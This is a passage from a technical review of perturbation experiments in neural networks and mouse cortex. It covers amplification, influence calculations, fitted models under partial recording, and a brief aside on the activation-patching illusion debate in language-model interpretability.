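They also studied a network with separate embedding and encoding patterns, u and v, at right angles. This component doesn't feed back onto itself, yet an input very close to u still produced a response more than 13 times smaller than a random input did. The suppressed direction is narrow: without the random connections, an input exactly along u would pass unchanged, but one less than 6 degrees away would shrink to a tenth. An input along v would grow about tenfold. This fits the theory of Dinc and colleagues, in which the encoding weights determine which changes in activity matter.

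Their flip-flop experiment gave a different result partly because a flip-flop has strong positive feedback near the boundary between its memories. The flip-flop network is also at a stable equilibrium before the pulse, but its dominant connections have little effect there. In the five-unit network, saturation reduces the effective c from 3.6 to about 0.01. The units then barely respond to a small pulse, and feedback neither suppresses nor amplifies it. A pulse that flips the bit pushes the network far from its equilibrium, where Wan and Rosenbaum's linear analysis no longer applies.

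Brief pulses are also shorter than the inputs in Wan and Rosenbaum's main analysis, which are constant or change slowly and so give the feedback time to build up. In their first example, without the random connections, a pulse lasting half a time constant would produce a response about 4 times smaller along u than in another direction, compared with 11 times smaller for a constant input.

Wan and Rosenbaum also measure a different outcome, the total size of the response, whereas Dinc and colleagues measure whether a stored variable changes. A pulse can cause a large response without changing κ, as the pulses to the tuned-only units did. Wan and Rosenbaum therefore show that inputs misaligned with the dominant connections are the most effective at producing activity, not necessarily at changing a stored variable.

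Suppression is still a practical concern for pulse experiments, particularly in models of the cortex. Wan and Rosenbaum simulated a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. When they gave the same input to all units within each population, the response was more than 13 times smaller than when they gave a random pattern of the same size. Uniform stimulation is easiest to deliver, but in such a network it could make influential units look ineffective. Comparing it with patterned stimulation and recording the stimulated units' responses would reveal this problem.

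### Pulses that create unnatural activity

Like silencing, a pulse can mislead by producing a combination of activities that never occurs in the intact network. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate this with a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. The Martian would learn little about how the clock works by moving single atoms at random, and would do better to move all the atoms of one cogwheel together, which turns the cogwheel without breaking it. They argue that experimenters should likewise try to keep activity on what they call the intrinsic manifold, the set of activity patterns that occur naturally during the task.

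A random pulse is unlikely to do this in a large network, and it will usually also overlap little with the encoding weights. In a network of 100 units with two latent variables, only about 14 per cent of the length of a random pattern of activity lies along the encoding weights (√(2/100)), and the share shrinks as the network grows. Dinc and colleagues therefore predict that the changes in activity that affect behaviour should span only as many dimensions as there are latent variables, however complex the recorded activity looks. They add that pushing one latent variable may be the best way to change another, because the variables interact.

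According to Jazayeri and Afraz, an unnatural pulse that has no effect gives one of the least informative results an experiment can produce. They list three possible explanations, and each has a counterpart in the five-unit network. The stimulated units may be irrelevant, like E. The experimenter may have stimulated too few units to control the outcome, as with a pulse to A alone. Or the units may contain the code but the pulse may not change it, as when small opposite changes to A and B leave κ unchanged.

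An unnatural pulse that changes behaviour in a specific, predictable way can be very informative, because it shows that the unnatural part of the pattern didn't matter. For example, electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see unfamiliar flashes, which suggests that the activity is unlike anything the eyes produce. Strong stimulation there still triggers a reflexive turn towards where the flash appears, so this response cannot require a fully natural pattern. Unspecific changes are harder to interpret. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment that stimulated the retina at a resolution close to the width of a single cone, one of its colour-sensitive cells. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that if the study of colour vision had begun with such experiments, researchers might have missed that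 it relies on three types of cone.

A perfectly natural pulse would not help to identify coding units either. In the five-unit network, all five activities are equal in every natural resting state, so a pulse that kept them equal would act on E as much as on A and could not show which one mattered. Jazayeri and Afraz accept that a useful perturbation has to break some correlations, and they recommend keeping the pattern natural within the chosen set of units while breaking its relation to the rest. Pulsing A, B, C and D together does this, because the four stay equal to one another, as in a normal switch, while E receives no pulse. If such a pulse works, the experimenter can try smaller sets. If it fails, other units must be involved.

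The same reasoning applies to time, because a pattern that is natural early in a trial may be unnatural later. This hardly matters for a flip-flop network at rest, whose activity stays the same until the next input, but it matters more in networks that hold a memory in slowly changing activity. There, a pulse that copies a pattern from the wrong moment could disrupt the memory even if the pattern represents the right bit. Less precise interventions can still answer some questions. Cooling a song-control area in birds slowed the song without changing its overall structure, which showed that the area controls the song's timing even though the cooling gave the neural activity an unnatural speed.

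### Effects through a normally inactive pathway

An intervention can also succeed through a part of the network that is normally inactive, as in the small circuit of Grant and colleagues. This possibility led to a dispute in research on language models. Researchers there often use activation patching, in which they replace part of a model's activity with its value from another input and see whether the output changes to match. The replaced part can be a pattern across many units, called a subspace.

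Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change a model's output as if the patch had changed a feature's value, even though the model does not normally use that subspace for the feature. The patch combines activity that varies with the feature but does not affect the output, and a normally dormant pathway that does affect it.

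Adding a unit F to the five-unit network illustrates this. F gets no input from the task, and its encoding weight is 3 instead of 0.9. E varies with the bit but has no effect on κ, while F could affect κ but stays at zero during the task. Suppose the network holds the positive bit, so that E is near +1. An experimenter replaces the average activity of E and F with its value from a trial with the negative bit, and leaves the difference between the two units unchanged. This lowers the average from 0.5 to −0.5, so E drops to 0 and F to −1. If the experimenter holds them there, F pulls κ down by 3 and the bit flips. A, B, C and D were holding the bit, but the result makes it look as if the average of E and F carried it. Replacing E's activity alone would have had no effect, and neither would replacing F's, which is zero in both trials.

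In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their interventions.

Units G and H, whose contributions to κ cancel, show how the definition could be too broad. Giving G its value from a trial with the opposite bit flips the memory. G is a single unit with a large encoding weight, and changing it alone changes κ, even though the network does not rely on G to hold the bit. Yet the result counts as an illusion if we describe the change to G as a change in the average of G and H, which varies with the bit but has no effect, plus a change in their difference, which has a large effect but is normally zero.

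The two sides disagree less about patching itself. Makelov and colleagues do not consider it unsuitable for interpreting models, and they explore what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is the one the model uses. Wu and colleagues credit the examples from Makelov and colleagues with advancing the field.

Pulses raise the same problem, since a strong pulse can activate units that are silent during the task. A pulse to F would flip the bit, which correctly shows that F can influence κ. To test whether F also helps hold the bit, the experimenter has to record F without a pulse. F stays at zero whichever bit the network holds, so it contributes nothing to the memory. For a pattern that spans several units, the experimenter can pulse each unit separately and check which are active in the intact network. In the example, the pulses would show that F has influence and E does not,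 and the recordings would show that E is active and F never is.

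## When small signals drive the outcome and large signals follow

A flip-flop network rests at a stable state between pulses, so the timing of a perturbation hardly matters. Other networks pass a signal from one group of units to the next, amplifying it along the way. In these networks, a unit with a weak signal early in the trial may determine the outcome, while a unit with a strong signal may only reflect an outcome that earlier activity has already determined.

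### Influence depends on the time left

A unit's influence on a later output is the derivative of that output with respect to the unit's present activity. It gives the change in the output if one changes the activity slightly now and disturbs nothing else. In a linear network one can calculate it exactly. Taking the time constant as the unit of time, the network is

dx/dt = A x
y = c · x

where x lists the activities, A combines the connections with the decay of each unit (A = W − I), and c lists the output weights. If no input arrives for a time s, the state changes from x to exp(As) x, where exp is the matrix version of the exponential function. The output is then c · exp(As) x, and its derivative with respect to x is

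q(s) = exp(Aᵀs) c

The table Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, which reverses the direction of every connection. Running the network backwards from the output weights therefore gives q, with each unit collecting influence from the units it drives. One such run gives the influence of every unit at every time. Mathematicians call q the adjoint.

Two units are enough for an example. Unit 1 drives unit 2 with a gain of 5, and both decay at rate 1. At time 0, a brief input sets unit 1 to 1, and the output is the activity of unit 2 at time 2. The activities at time t are

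x1 = e^(−t)
x2 = 5t e^(−t)

and the influences, with s = 2 − t left, are

q1 = 5s e^(−s)
q2 = e^(−s)

| Time | Activity of unit 1 | Activity of unit 2 | Influence of unit 1 | Influence of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.00 |

At time 1, unit 2 is five times as active as unit 1 but has a fifth of its influence. The rankings by activity and by influence disagree from time 0.2 to time 1.8, which is most of the delay. Just before the end, unit 1 has no time left to act through unit 2, so unit 2 becomes more influential.

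Suppose the input is +1 or −1 at random, so that the activities carry its sign. If each unit's recording has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of unit 2's recorded activity at time 1 identifies the input 97 per cent of the time, and the sign of unit 1's only 64 per cent. An experimenter who pulsed the unit whose activity best identifies the input would choose unit 2, which is the wrong one. The encoding weights distinguish the two units (5 for unit 1 and zero for unit 2), but the experimenter could not tell from them when each unit matters.

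Silencing gives another ranking. At every moment of the delay, the sum of each unit's activity times its influence equals the final output, 1.35, because the present state fully determines what follows. At time 1 each unit contributes half of the output, so resetting either one to zero for an instant would halve it. At time 0.5, resetting unit 1 would remove three quarters of the output. The ranking differs because a momentary reset measures how much of the output depends on a unit's present activity, while a pulse of fixed size measures how sensitive the output is to a change.

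A unit's influence can even have the opposite sign to its tuning. Suppose that unit P excites both itself and unit Q with a strength of 2.5, while Q inhibits both with the same strength. The difference between their activities behaves like unit 1 of the chain, and their sum like unit 2 (each divided by √2). With the corresponding input and output, P and Q have activities of 1.56 and 1.04 at time 1, so they look like two units tuned to the same stimulus. But their influences are 1.56 and −1.04. Exciting Q lowers the later output, although Q is more active when that output is going to be high. The rule from the last section, which sets the sign of a pulse by the unit's tuning, would therefore give Q a pulse of the wrong sign.

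### When amplification is worth its cost

A memory network does not have to work like this. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied when amplification is efficient. Their linear networks receive a number as a brief pulse and must output the same number after a delay T. The output is unconstrained at all other times, so many networks can do the task. To choose among them, Qian and Pehlevan penalize squared recurrent and input weights, as well as squared activity summed over all units and all time. A parameter λ sets how strongly weights are penalized relative to activity. They fix the overall size of the output weights because a network could otherwise reduce its activity by using a tiny signal and a very large readout.

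If weights are heavily penalized, the best network has a single recurrent component, aligned with both the input and the output weights. For delays of at least one time constant, feedback through this component almost exactly cancels the decay, so the network holds the stored number along one direction. The most active pattern is then also the one that most influences the output.

Qian and Pehlevan show that ordinary training from small starting weights leads to a similar aligned network if the recurrent weights are kept stable. This may partly explain why the best-tuned units in the flip-flop networks of Dinc and colleagues were mostly coding units. It also means that tuning may predict influence better in networks trained in the usual way than in a brain, where other constraints may apply.

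To limit total activity, a network can keep the signal small during the delay and amplify it just before the output is due. A long chain can do this if each unit drives the next with a gain well above its decay rate, so that only the last few units become very active. With N units, a suitable chain can reduce the total activity to about πT/N, and Qian and Pehlevan prove that no linear network of N units can go below T/N. They also construct a network from oscillating pairs of units that follows the same scaling, so amplification does not require a literal chain. Both designs need large weights.

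Between these extremes, they optimised networks of up to 50 units numerically. As the penalty on weights fell, the networks used more recurrent components, in something like a chain with added feedback. The patterns with the most variance were then different from the patterns with the most influence. The activity still stayed in a few dimensions, probably because the last stages of amplification were so much larger than the earlier ones. A recording of such a network would therefore suggest a much simpler mechanism than the one in its weights.

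### Small signals make a network sensitive to noise

A network that amplifies small signals also amplifies small disturbances. If independent noise enters every unit throughout the delay, it adds output variance equal to the noise strength times the sum of all squared influences over the delay. Qian and Pehlevan use this sum, extended over all later times, to measure noise sensitivity.

Activity and noise sensitivity cannot both be small. As in the two-unit chain, activity times influence, added up over the units, gives the final output at every moment. The task requires an output of 1 for an input of 1, so

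Σ q_i(T − t) x_i(t) = 1

throughout the delay. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum cannot exceed the length of the list of activities times the length of the list of influences. If the activities are small, the influences must therefore be large. Integrating over the delay gives T on the left-hand side's total, and applying the same inequality to the integral gives

T² ≤ E_x E_q

where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q the total squared influence. The product of activity cost and noise sensitivity is thus at least the square of the delay.

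The two-unit chain shows the trade-off between activity (E_x) and sensitivity to noise (E_q). To produce an output of 1 at time 2, it needs an input of 0.74, which gives an E_x of 3.69 and an E_q of 6.75. A single unit that excites itself can do the same task. Its activity is lowest with a self-connection of 0.75, where E_x is 5.44 and E_q is 2. The chain uses about a third less activity but is more than three times as sensitive to noise. For both networks, the product of E_x and E_q is well above the bound of 4. In longer chains, sensitivity grows exponentially with length if the gain is above the decay rate.

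When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty on noise sensitivity, the optimised networks stayed active during the delay instead of becoming almost silent. Patterns that had been tiny became large enough to detect, and the activity spread over more dimensions as the penalty on weights decreased. Extremely weak driving signals are therefore less plausible in a system with a lot of internal noise, such as a brain, although moderately weak ones remain possible.

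The bound concerns the absolute size of the noise in the output. If the signal-to-noise ratio matters instead, amplification can be worthwhile because it enlarges both the signal and the noise. Amplification may also help a network with noisy output cells, because noise that enters after the amplifying stage stays the same size while the signal grows.

### Influence in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network, a unit's influence also depends on the network's state. One can still run the calculation backwards, but each step has to use the slope of every unit's response at that unit's activity at that moment.

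When the five-unit network is at rest and its units are saturated, a small change in A's activity has an influence of only 0.33 on κ one time constant later. When κ is balanced at zero, the influence is about 12. These figures apply only to very small changes, so the calculation can suggest where to apply a pulse but cannot substitute for applying one.

Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 80 tanh units to remember whether a stimulus was +1 or −1. When training penalized weights heavily, the networks stored the answer in stable states. When the penalty on weights was small enough relative to the penalty on activity, the stable states disappeared and the networks used a precisely timed burst instead. The strict bound does not apply to nonlinear networks, but total squared influence was still roughly inversely proportional to activity.

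They then tested whether small signals could change a decision. In this task, a network receives a "left" or "right" cue, waits, and responds after a go signal. They trained 420 networks of 128 units each to reproduce the average choice signal from the premotor cortex of mice, using seven weight penalties and three noise levels. This signal is a weighted sum of the recorded activity, so individual units did not have to resemble neurons.

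Early in the delay, they pushed the activity either along the choice direction, which best separated left from right trials, or along residual directions. A residual direction is a pattern of activity at right angles to the directions that distinguish the trial types. They counted a flip if the final output was within a quarter of the usual left-right difference from its normal value for the opposite choice. As the penalty on activity increased relative to the penalty on weights, residual directions emerged that could often flip the choice.

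An intermediate setting fitted the mouse data best. Networks trained with a very large penalty on activity lost the choice signal too quickly after the go signal, and those trained with a very large penalty on weights never lost it. Networks also had to be trained with noise to keep the choice when the go signal came late. A balance between these penalties is therefore a plausible explanation for residual influence in the cortex, but the results do not show that evolution or learning minimises them.

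The flip test has two limits. The pushes had the same range of sizes in every direction, although activity normally varies less along a residual direction. So a push that is normal along the choice direction may be far outside the natural range along a residual one. All the pushes also came early in the delay, when an amplifying network should be most sensitive to its early signals. Later pushes might have given a different ranking.

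### What photostimulation shows in mice

In *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023) looked for amplification in the premotor cortex of mice that had to remember which movement to make. In their recordings, choice selectivity (the difference in activity between the two choices) grew as it passed through a sequence of directions in activity space. They used the same recordings to estimate how strongly activity along each direction would affect the animal's choice. Early directions had little selectivity but a large predicted influence, and late directions had the reverse.

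As a result, a neuron's estimated influence was only weakly correlated with its selectivity. Many neurons selective for one choice were predicted to push the animal towards the other, as unit Q does in the two-unit example. This could explain why stimulating neurons sometimes has effects that seem to contradict their tuning.

Daie and colleagues also used experiments in which light stimulated selected neurons, because a sequence in a recording does not prove that early activity causes later activity. Activity along the early directions triggered activity along the later ones and biased the mice's choices in the predicted way. This is direct evidence that weakly selective activity can drive both the later choice signal and behaviour. The influence assigned to each neuron is still an estimate, as is the small influence assigned to the late directions.

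### What a fitted model adds

Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues modeled the same area in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025, revised 2026). They used recordings of 7,884 neurons from mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and licked left or right. The model of each hemisphere had one unit for every recorded neuron, and they trained it to reproduce each neuron's average activity on correct left and right trials.

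The connections of the main model act through ten dimensions, each a weighted sum of activities. Three are coding dimensions, which separate the trial types during the tone, the delay and the response, and the other seven are residual. In the recordings, the three coding dimensions accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variance. A trained model with just three dimensions could explain almost 90 per cent, but only when its dimensions differed greatly from those found in the data. Going from three to twelve dimensions raised the explained variance only to 97 per cent but greatly improved the match with the coding dimensions. Explained variance alone would have given little reason to include the residual dimensions.

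Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues then gave the model 100-millisecond pulses at various times in the delay. Pulses along the choice dimension usually shifted the activity only briefly. Pulses along a few of the residual dimensions often flipped the choice, although each accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variance. The pattern was similar across models with 9 to 13 dimensions, both hemispheres and different random starts.

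The choice dimension became more sensitive late in the delay, so a pulse just before the go signal could make it look important, while an earlier pulse of the same size would not. Some of this increase in sensitivity could arise because a late pulse leaves less time for recovery before the flip is measured.

Pulses outside all ten dimensions had no effect on the choice, but this largely follows from the design of the model, whose connections do not read activity there. Comparing the residual and choice dimensions is more informative, because training could have given either kind the stronger influence.

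Experimenters can stimulate neurons more easily than whole dimensions, so Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also pulsed small groups of model neurons. The neurons most aligned with the choice dimension fired at 14 spikes per second on average during the delay, and their rates differed by 15 between left and right trials. Those most aligned with an influential residual dimension fired at 4 spikes per second, with a difference of only 0.3. Pulsing the choice neurons weakened the choice signal, which shows that the pulse affected them, but the signal recovered when the pulse ended. Pulsing 20 to 30 of the residual neurons eliminated the separation between left and right and flipped the choice. Pulsing random groups of the same size would show how unusual the residual neurons are.

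### Amplification that ends in an attractor

Amplification and stable memory states may be compatible explanations. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) contrast attractor models with feedforward models, which pass a memory along a sequence of activity patterns, and argue that neither can explain how the neural code for a memory changes over time.

In the model of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, residual and coding dimensions drive one another asymmetrically early in the delay, so small deviations grow. The activity then settles into one of two stable states, one for each choice. A small early push can determine which state the network reaches, whereas a push along the choice dimension may fade because it does not engage the amplifying connections.

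Recordings support the later part of this account. On trials where the go signal came after 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, the recorded choice signal had levelled off by 1.2 seconds. This fits a stable state, but a steady signal could also come from another brain area. The stability of the two states and the amplification before them are properties of the fitted model.

*Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding in the prefrontal cortex* (Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar order of events. Activity quickly left the most amplifying directions and only slowly entered the most persistent ones. Early in the delay, more than half of the variance lay outside both sets of directions. Dividing the delay into just an amplifying phase and a persistent phase would miss this intermediate stage.

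### How far to trust influence in a fitted model

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues applied every pulse to a model, not to the cortex. The model learned from average activity on two kinds of trial, and these averages do not directly show how the cortex would respond if its activity were pushed elsewhere. The model's response there therefore also depends on the training procedure and the assumption of a few dimensions. Models trained from different random starts agree, so the result is not an accident of one training run, but they all share that procedure and assumption.

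The networks of Qian and Pehlevan show that this concern is real. They all learned to match the same recorded choice signal, but whether pushes along residual dimensions could flip their choices depended on the penalties used in training. Matching thousands of individual neurons, as Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues did, constrains a model much more than matching one weighted sum, but it still may not determine the response to a pulse. The photostimulation results of Daie and colleagues therefore provide important independent support, although they do not test each residual dimension of the model.

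Researchers can use errors to study influence within the natural range of activity. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted the model to 102 neurons recorded simultaneously in one session, giving it a small input that was constant within each trial but varied between trials. A linear readout of these inputs distinguished correct trials from errors with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they applied similar inputs to the model, inputs confined to the coding dimensions did not reliably cause errors, but inputs with a large enough residual part did.

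This suggests that ordinary fluctuations in residual activity can change a decision. But the fit used activity from the response period as well as the delay, so the fitted input could partly reflect the choice the mouse had made rather than a fluctuation that came before it. A stricter test would fit the inputs only to activity before the go signal and then predict the errors.

They also extended the model to the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the premotor cortex. Disturbing residual activity in the model's thalamus disrupted the choice signal in the cortex, while disturbing activity along the thalamus's choice dimension had little effect. Earlier experiments had shown that silencing this part of the thalamus in mice makes premotor activity collapse, so the cortex depends on the thalamus, but they did not show which thalamic signals it depends on.

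### Testing low-variance activity

In an artificial network, the backward calculation gives a curve of influence over time for each unit. An experimenter can check the curve with small pulses near the start, middle and end of the delay. This should be repeated for every stored value, because influence depends on the state. The experimenter also has to measure the output when the task uses it. In the two-unit chain, a pulse to unit 1 at time 1 does not affect unit 2 immediately, and its effect peaks one time constant later.

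Two sizes of pulse are worth using, one fixed and one scaled to the unit's own activity. At time 1 of the chain, raising a unit's activity by 0.1 changes the output by 0.18 for unit 1 and 0.04 for unit 2. Raising it by a tenth of its own value changes the output by 0.07 for either unit. The fixed pulse shows where the network is sensitive, and the scaled pulse shows whether changes of a natural size there would matter.

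Dimension reduction can remove the influential activity before any test begins. Unit 2 accounts for 96 per cent of the variance across the two units at time 1, so an experimenter who kept only enough units to cover 95 per cent would discard unit 1. The same cutoff could have discarded the low-variance component that Hawes and Nolan's navigation network needed. An experimenter who has the weights can calculate how much of q lies in the discarded part at each time. Without the weights, an experimenter can pulse the leading patterns of the discarded part one at a time, starting early in the delay, which is more likely to find the influential patterns than pulsing at random.

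## Applying the tests to brains and partly recorded networks

In a brain, experimenters usually don't know the connection weights and can record only some of the neurons. So researchers often study a fitted network instead, like those in the last section, but a good fit does not show that the network produces the activity the way the brain does.

Suppose an experimenter records unit E of the five-unit network and an exact copy of E, and doesn't know that A, B, C and D exist. Both recorded units follow the bit, so a fitted network of two units must sustain the bit by itself. If each gets an encoding weight of 1.8, the sum of n × m is 3.6 and κ obeys the same equation as before. The fitted network reproduces the recording perfectly, but it turns two tuned-only units into coding units, so it wrongly predicts that a strong opposing pulse to both will flip the bit.

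### Neurons that nobody recorded

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed that this kind of error arises with standard fitting methods. They simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, in which feedback cancels decay along one direction of activity, so activity can stay at any level along that direction. The other was a chain, in which each pattern of activity drives later ones and none feeds back onto itself.

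They recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables. Both fits were excellent, and both models appeared to be line attractors. Other researchers had scored such models by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, treating any score above 1 as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next. In the real chain, no pattern outlasts a single neuron's time constant without input from earlier in the chain. A chain needs many stages to hold a memory for long, so a model with five latent variables can only imitate it with strong feedback.

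More data would not necessarily help. For linear networks driven by noise, Qian and colleagues derived the weights that a fit arrives at after an unlimited recording. Without regularisation, the formula is

Ŵ = P W S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹

where W holds the true weights, S is the covariance matrix of all the neurons' activities, and P picks out the recorded neurons. If the experimenter records every neuron, Ŵ equals W.

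We can apply the formula to the two-unit chain from the last section, in which unit 1 drives unit 2 with a gain of 5 and neither has a self-connection. If both units receive equal, independent noise and the experimenter records only unit 2, the fit gives unit 2 a self-connection of 25/27, or about 0.93. Unit 2 then seems to hold its activity for 13.5 time constants, but input from unit 1 sustains it. The experimenter could detect this mistake by applying a pulse to unit 2. After one time constant, 37 per cent of the pulse's effect would remain, whereas the fitted model predicts 93 per cent. An experimenter who recorded only unit 1 would correctly find no self-connection.

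The error depends on the circuit as well as on which neurons are missing. Qian and colleagues found no spurious attractors when the true connections were symmetric, but found them in chains and in some low-rank networks. In nonlinear low-rank networks, partial recording could add stable points or repeating cycles that the real network lacked. These errors arose even under favourable conditions, where the fitted units obeyed the same equation as the real ones and the input was either known or pure noise. Two stable states in a fitted network are therefore weak evidence that a brain area stores a bit in an attractor. Qian and colleagues conclude that researchers need to perturb the activity directly to confirm an attractor.

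Other work on simulated systems supports their caution about good fits. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* warns that how well a model reconstructs neural activity can be an unreliable guide to whether its dynamics are right. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) argues that even a single-neuron model that recovers hidden states may have the wrong mechanism.

### Errors that remain when every neuron is recorded

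Recording every neuron removes this problem but not all errors. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that estimates of connections from activity are biased when neurons drive one another strongly, even with unlimited data from the whole network. Two neurons may be correlated only because both are connected to a third, and a good method has to distinguish this from a direct connection. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains that methods fail to make this distinction when their equations differ from those of the real network, which is inevitable with a brain. The methods then typically produce false connections.

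As a possible remedy, the Fiete Lab suggests measuring activity far from equilibrium, after a simple suppressive input. The five-unit network shows why this might help. At rest, a chance rise of 0.1 in A's activity raises the level that B approaches by only about 0.0003, because B is saturated. Just after a suppressive input has brought κ close to zero, the same rise affects B about 300 times as much. A rise in E's activity does not affect B in either state. The method still requires some independent noise in the units, because suppressing all five equally cannot by itself distinguish A from E.

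Anatomical data are another remedy. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested automatically discovered models on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one population of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections between the populations and relied on spurious feedback within the driven population, much as the two-unit fit did with E and its copy. Another model was given a list of the connections between the two populations, but not their strengths. It recovered the sign of the connections and the pattern of their strengths. After a strong push, its activity relaxed as in the true circuit, while the unconstrained model's activity oscillated. A wiring map could supply such a list for a real animal, though this test does not show how well the method would tolerate errors in the map.

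### Fitted networks tested on new interventions

A fitted network with the right mechanism should predict what happens when an experimenter disturbs the brain in a way that was not in the training data. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) used this as a test in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*.

They begin with two brain areas, X and Y, that are either both active or both silent on each trial. In a one-way circuit, an input activates X on half of the trials, and X always activates Y. In a two-way circuit, each area receives its own independent input on 29 per cent of trials, and either area always activates the other. At least one input then arrives on 1 − 0.71², or about half, of the trials, so the two circuits produce the same observations however long one records. Silencing Y distinguishes them, because X stays active on 50 per cent of trials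 in the one-way circuit but drops to 29 per cent in the two-way circuit.

Sourmpis and colleagues built a harder version with two circuits of spiking neurons, each with 250 neurons per area. Only one circuit had connections from Y back to X, but each neuron's average activity was almost the same in both. They recorded all 500 neurons for 2,000 trials and used half of the trials to train two kinds of network with one unit per neuron.

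The generic network had smooth, non-spiking units, and any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The biologically informed network had spiking units, each of which either only excited or only inhibited others (Dale's law). Its inhibitory units connected only within their own area, and a penalty kept connections between areas sparse. Training matched each neuron's average activity and how each area's total activity varied from trial to trial.

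Simulated light inactivated Y by exciting its inhibitory neurons, which silence their neighbours, and activated Y by exciting its excitatory neurons. The table gives the distance between the fitted and true activity of area X, where lower is better. Each variant removes one feature from the biologically informed network.

| Model | One-way circuit, no light | One-way circuit, light | Two-way circuit, no light | Two-way circuit, light |
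|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologically informed | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| With long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without sparsity | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without trial-to-trial matching | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The generic network fitted ordinary trials best, so choosing a model by that fit would have selected it, even though it was among the worst on trials with light. The network trained without trial-to-trial matching fitted ordinary trials worst but predicted the effects of light better than the generic network did.

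Dale's law and local inhibition made the clearest difference. Sourmpis and colleagues explain that these rules give the light the right immediate effect. Without them, a unit that represents an inhibitory neuron may excite its neighbours or connect directly to the other area. Neither spikes nor sparsity made a significant difference. Sparsity appeared to help a lot in the one-way circuit, but the estimate was very uncertain (1.37 ± 1.42 without it).

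They also compared the predicted and measured effects of the light on the share of trials on which X became active. The predictions were wrong by 7 percentage points on average for the biologically informed networks and 48.5 for the generic ones, in which silencing Y made X active on every trial. But silencing Y actually changed this share by only 0 points in one circuit and 3 in the other, so a model that always predicted no change would have done very well on the inactivations. The distances in the table are a more demanding test, and the biologically informed network, whose built-in rules were those of the circuits it had to imitate, still does better on them.

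The generic networks failed even though every neuron had been recorded, so missing neurons did not cause the failure. Recordings from a real brain also miss neurons, so both problems occur together.

### The same test with recordings from mice

Sourmpis and colleagues then used recordings from mice that felt a whisker move, waited one second for a sound, and licked for water. They took 250 neurons from each of six areas of cortex, combining neurons recorded in different sessions. Earlier experiments had silenced each area at different stages of the trial, and the models had to predict how much this changed the mice's licking.

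The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic network and 16 for the biologically informed one (p = 0.014). The generic network had again fitted the ordinary trials better. The biologically informed network predicted the effects of silencing well for the first sensory area in the pathway and for two motor areas near its end, but underestimated them for the other three areas.

This advantage is much smaller than in the simulation, and the test was not completely blind. Sourmpis and colleagues did not train the weights on trials with light, but they chose the strength of simulated light that best reproduced the mice's licking. It would also help to know the error of a model that always predicts no change. Because the recordings and the silencing took place in separate sessions, they could compare only behaviour, and a model could predict the right amount of licking with the wrong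 activity.

In the published peer review, a reviewer suggested that training on some of the perturbed trials might improve the models and make the built-in rules less important. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably help, but they had too few perturbed trials for each area, and training on them would have undermined the test of whether the rules helped with interventions the models had not been trained on.

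### Choosing neurons with a fitted network

An accurate fitted network would help in planning experiments. Running it backwards, as in the last section, gives the influence of each neuron at each moment on the jaw's total movement. The predicted effect of a small stimulation is this influence times the added input, summed over the stimulated neurons and moments. Measuring the same influences in an animal would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons and each time window.

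Sourmpis and colleagues tested the idea on networks fitted to the mouse recordings. For each 100-millisecond window of each trial, they stimulated the 20 units with the highest influence and reran the trial with the same random noise. This made the jaw move more, while stimulating the 20 units with the most negative influence made it move less. The method also worked in a spiking network, where a unit's output jumps between 0 and 1 and the influence has to be calculated with a smooth approximation.

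They also simulated an experiment in which a computer would choose which neurons to stimulate while the trial was under way. It would compare the activity so far with a bank of trials from the fitted network, find the closest match, and stimulate the neurons that were most influential in that match. This increased or decreased the simulated movement as intended. However, another fitted network stood in for the mouse, so the result shows that the procedure works when the model is good but doesn't show that current models are good enough.

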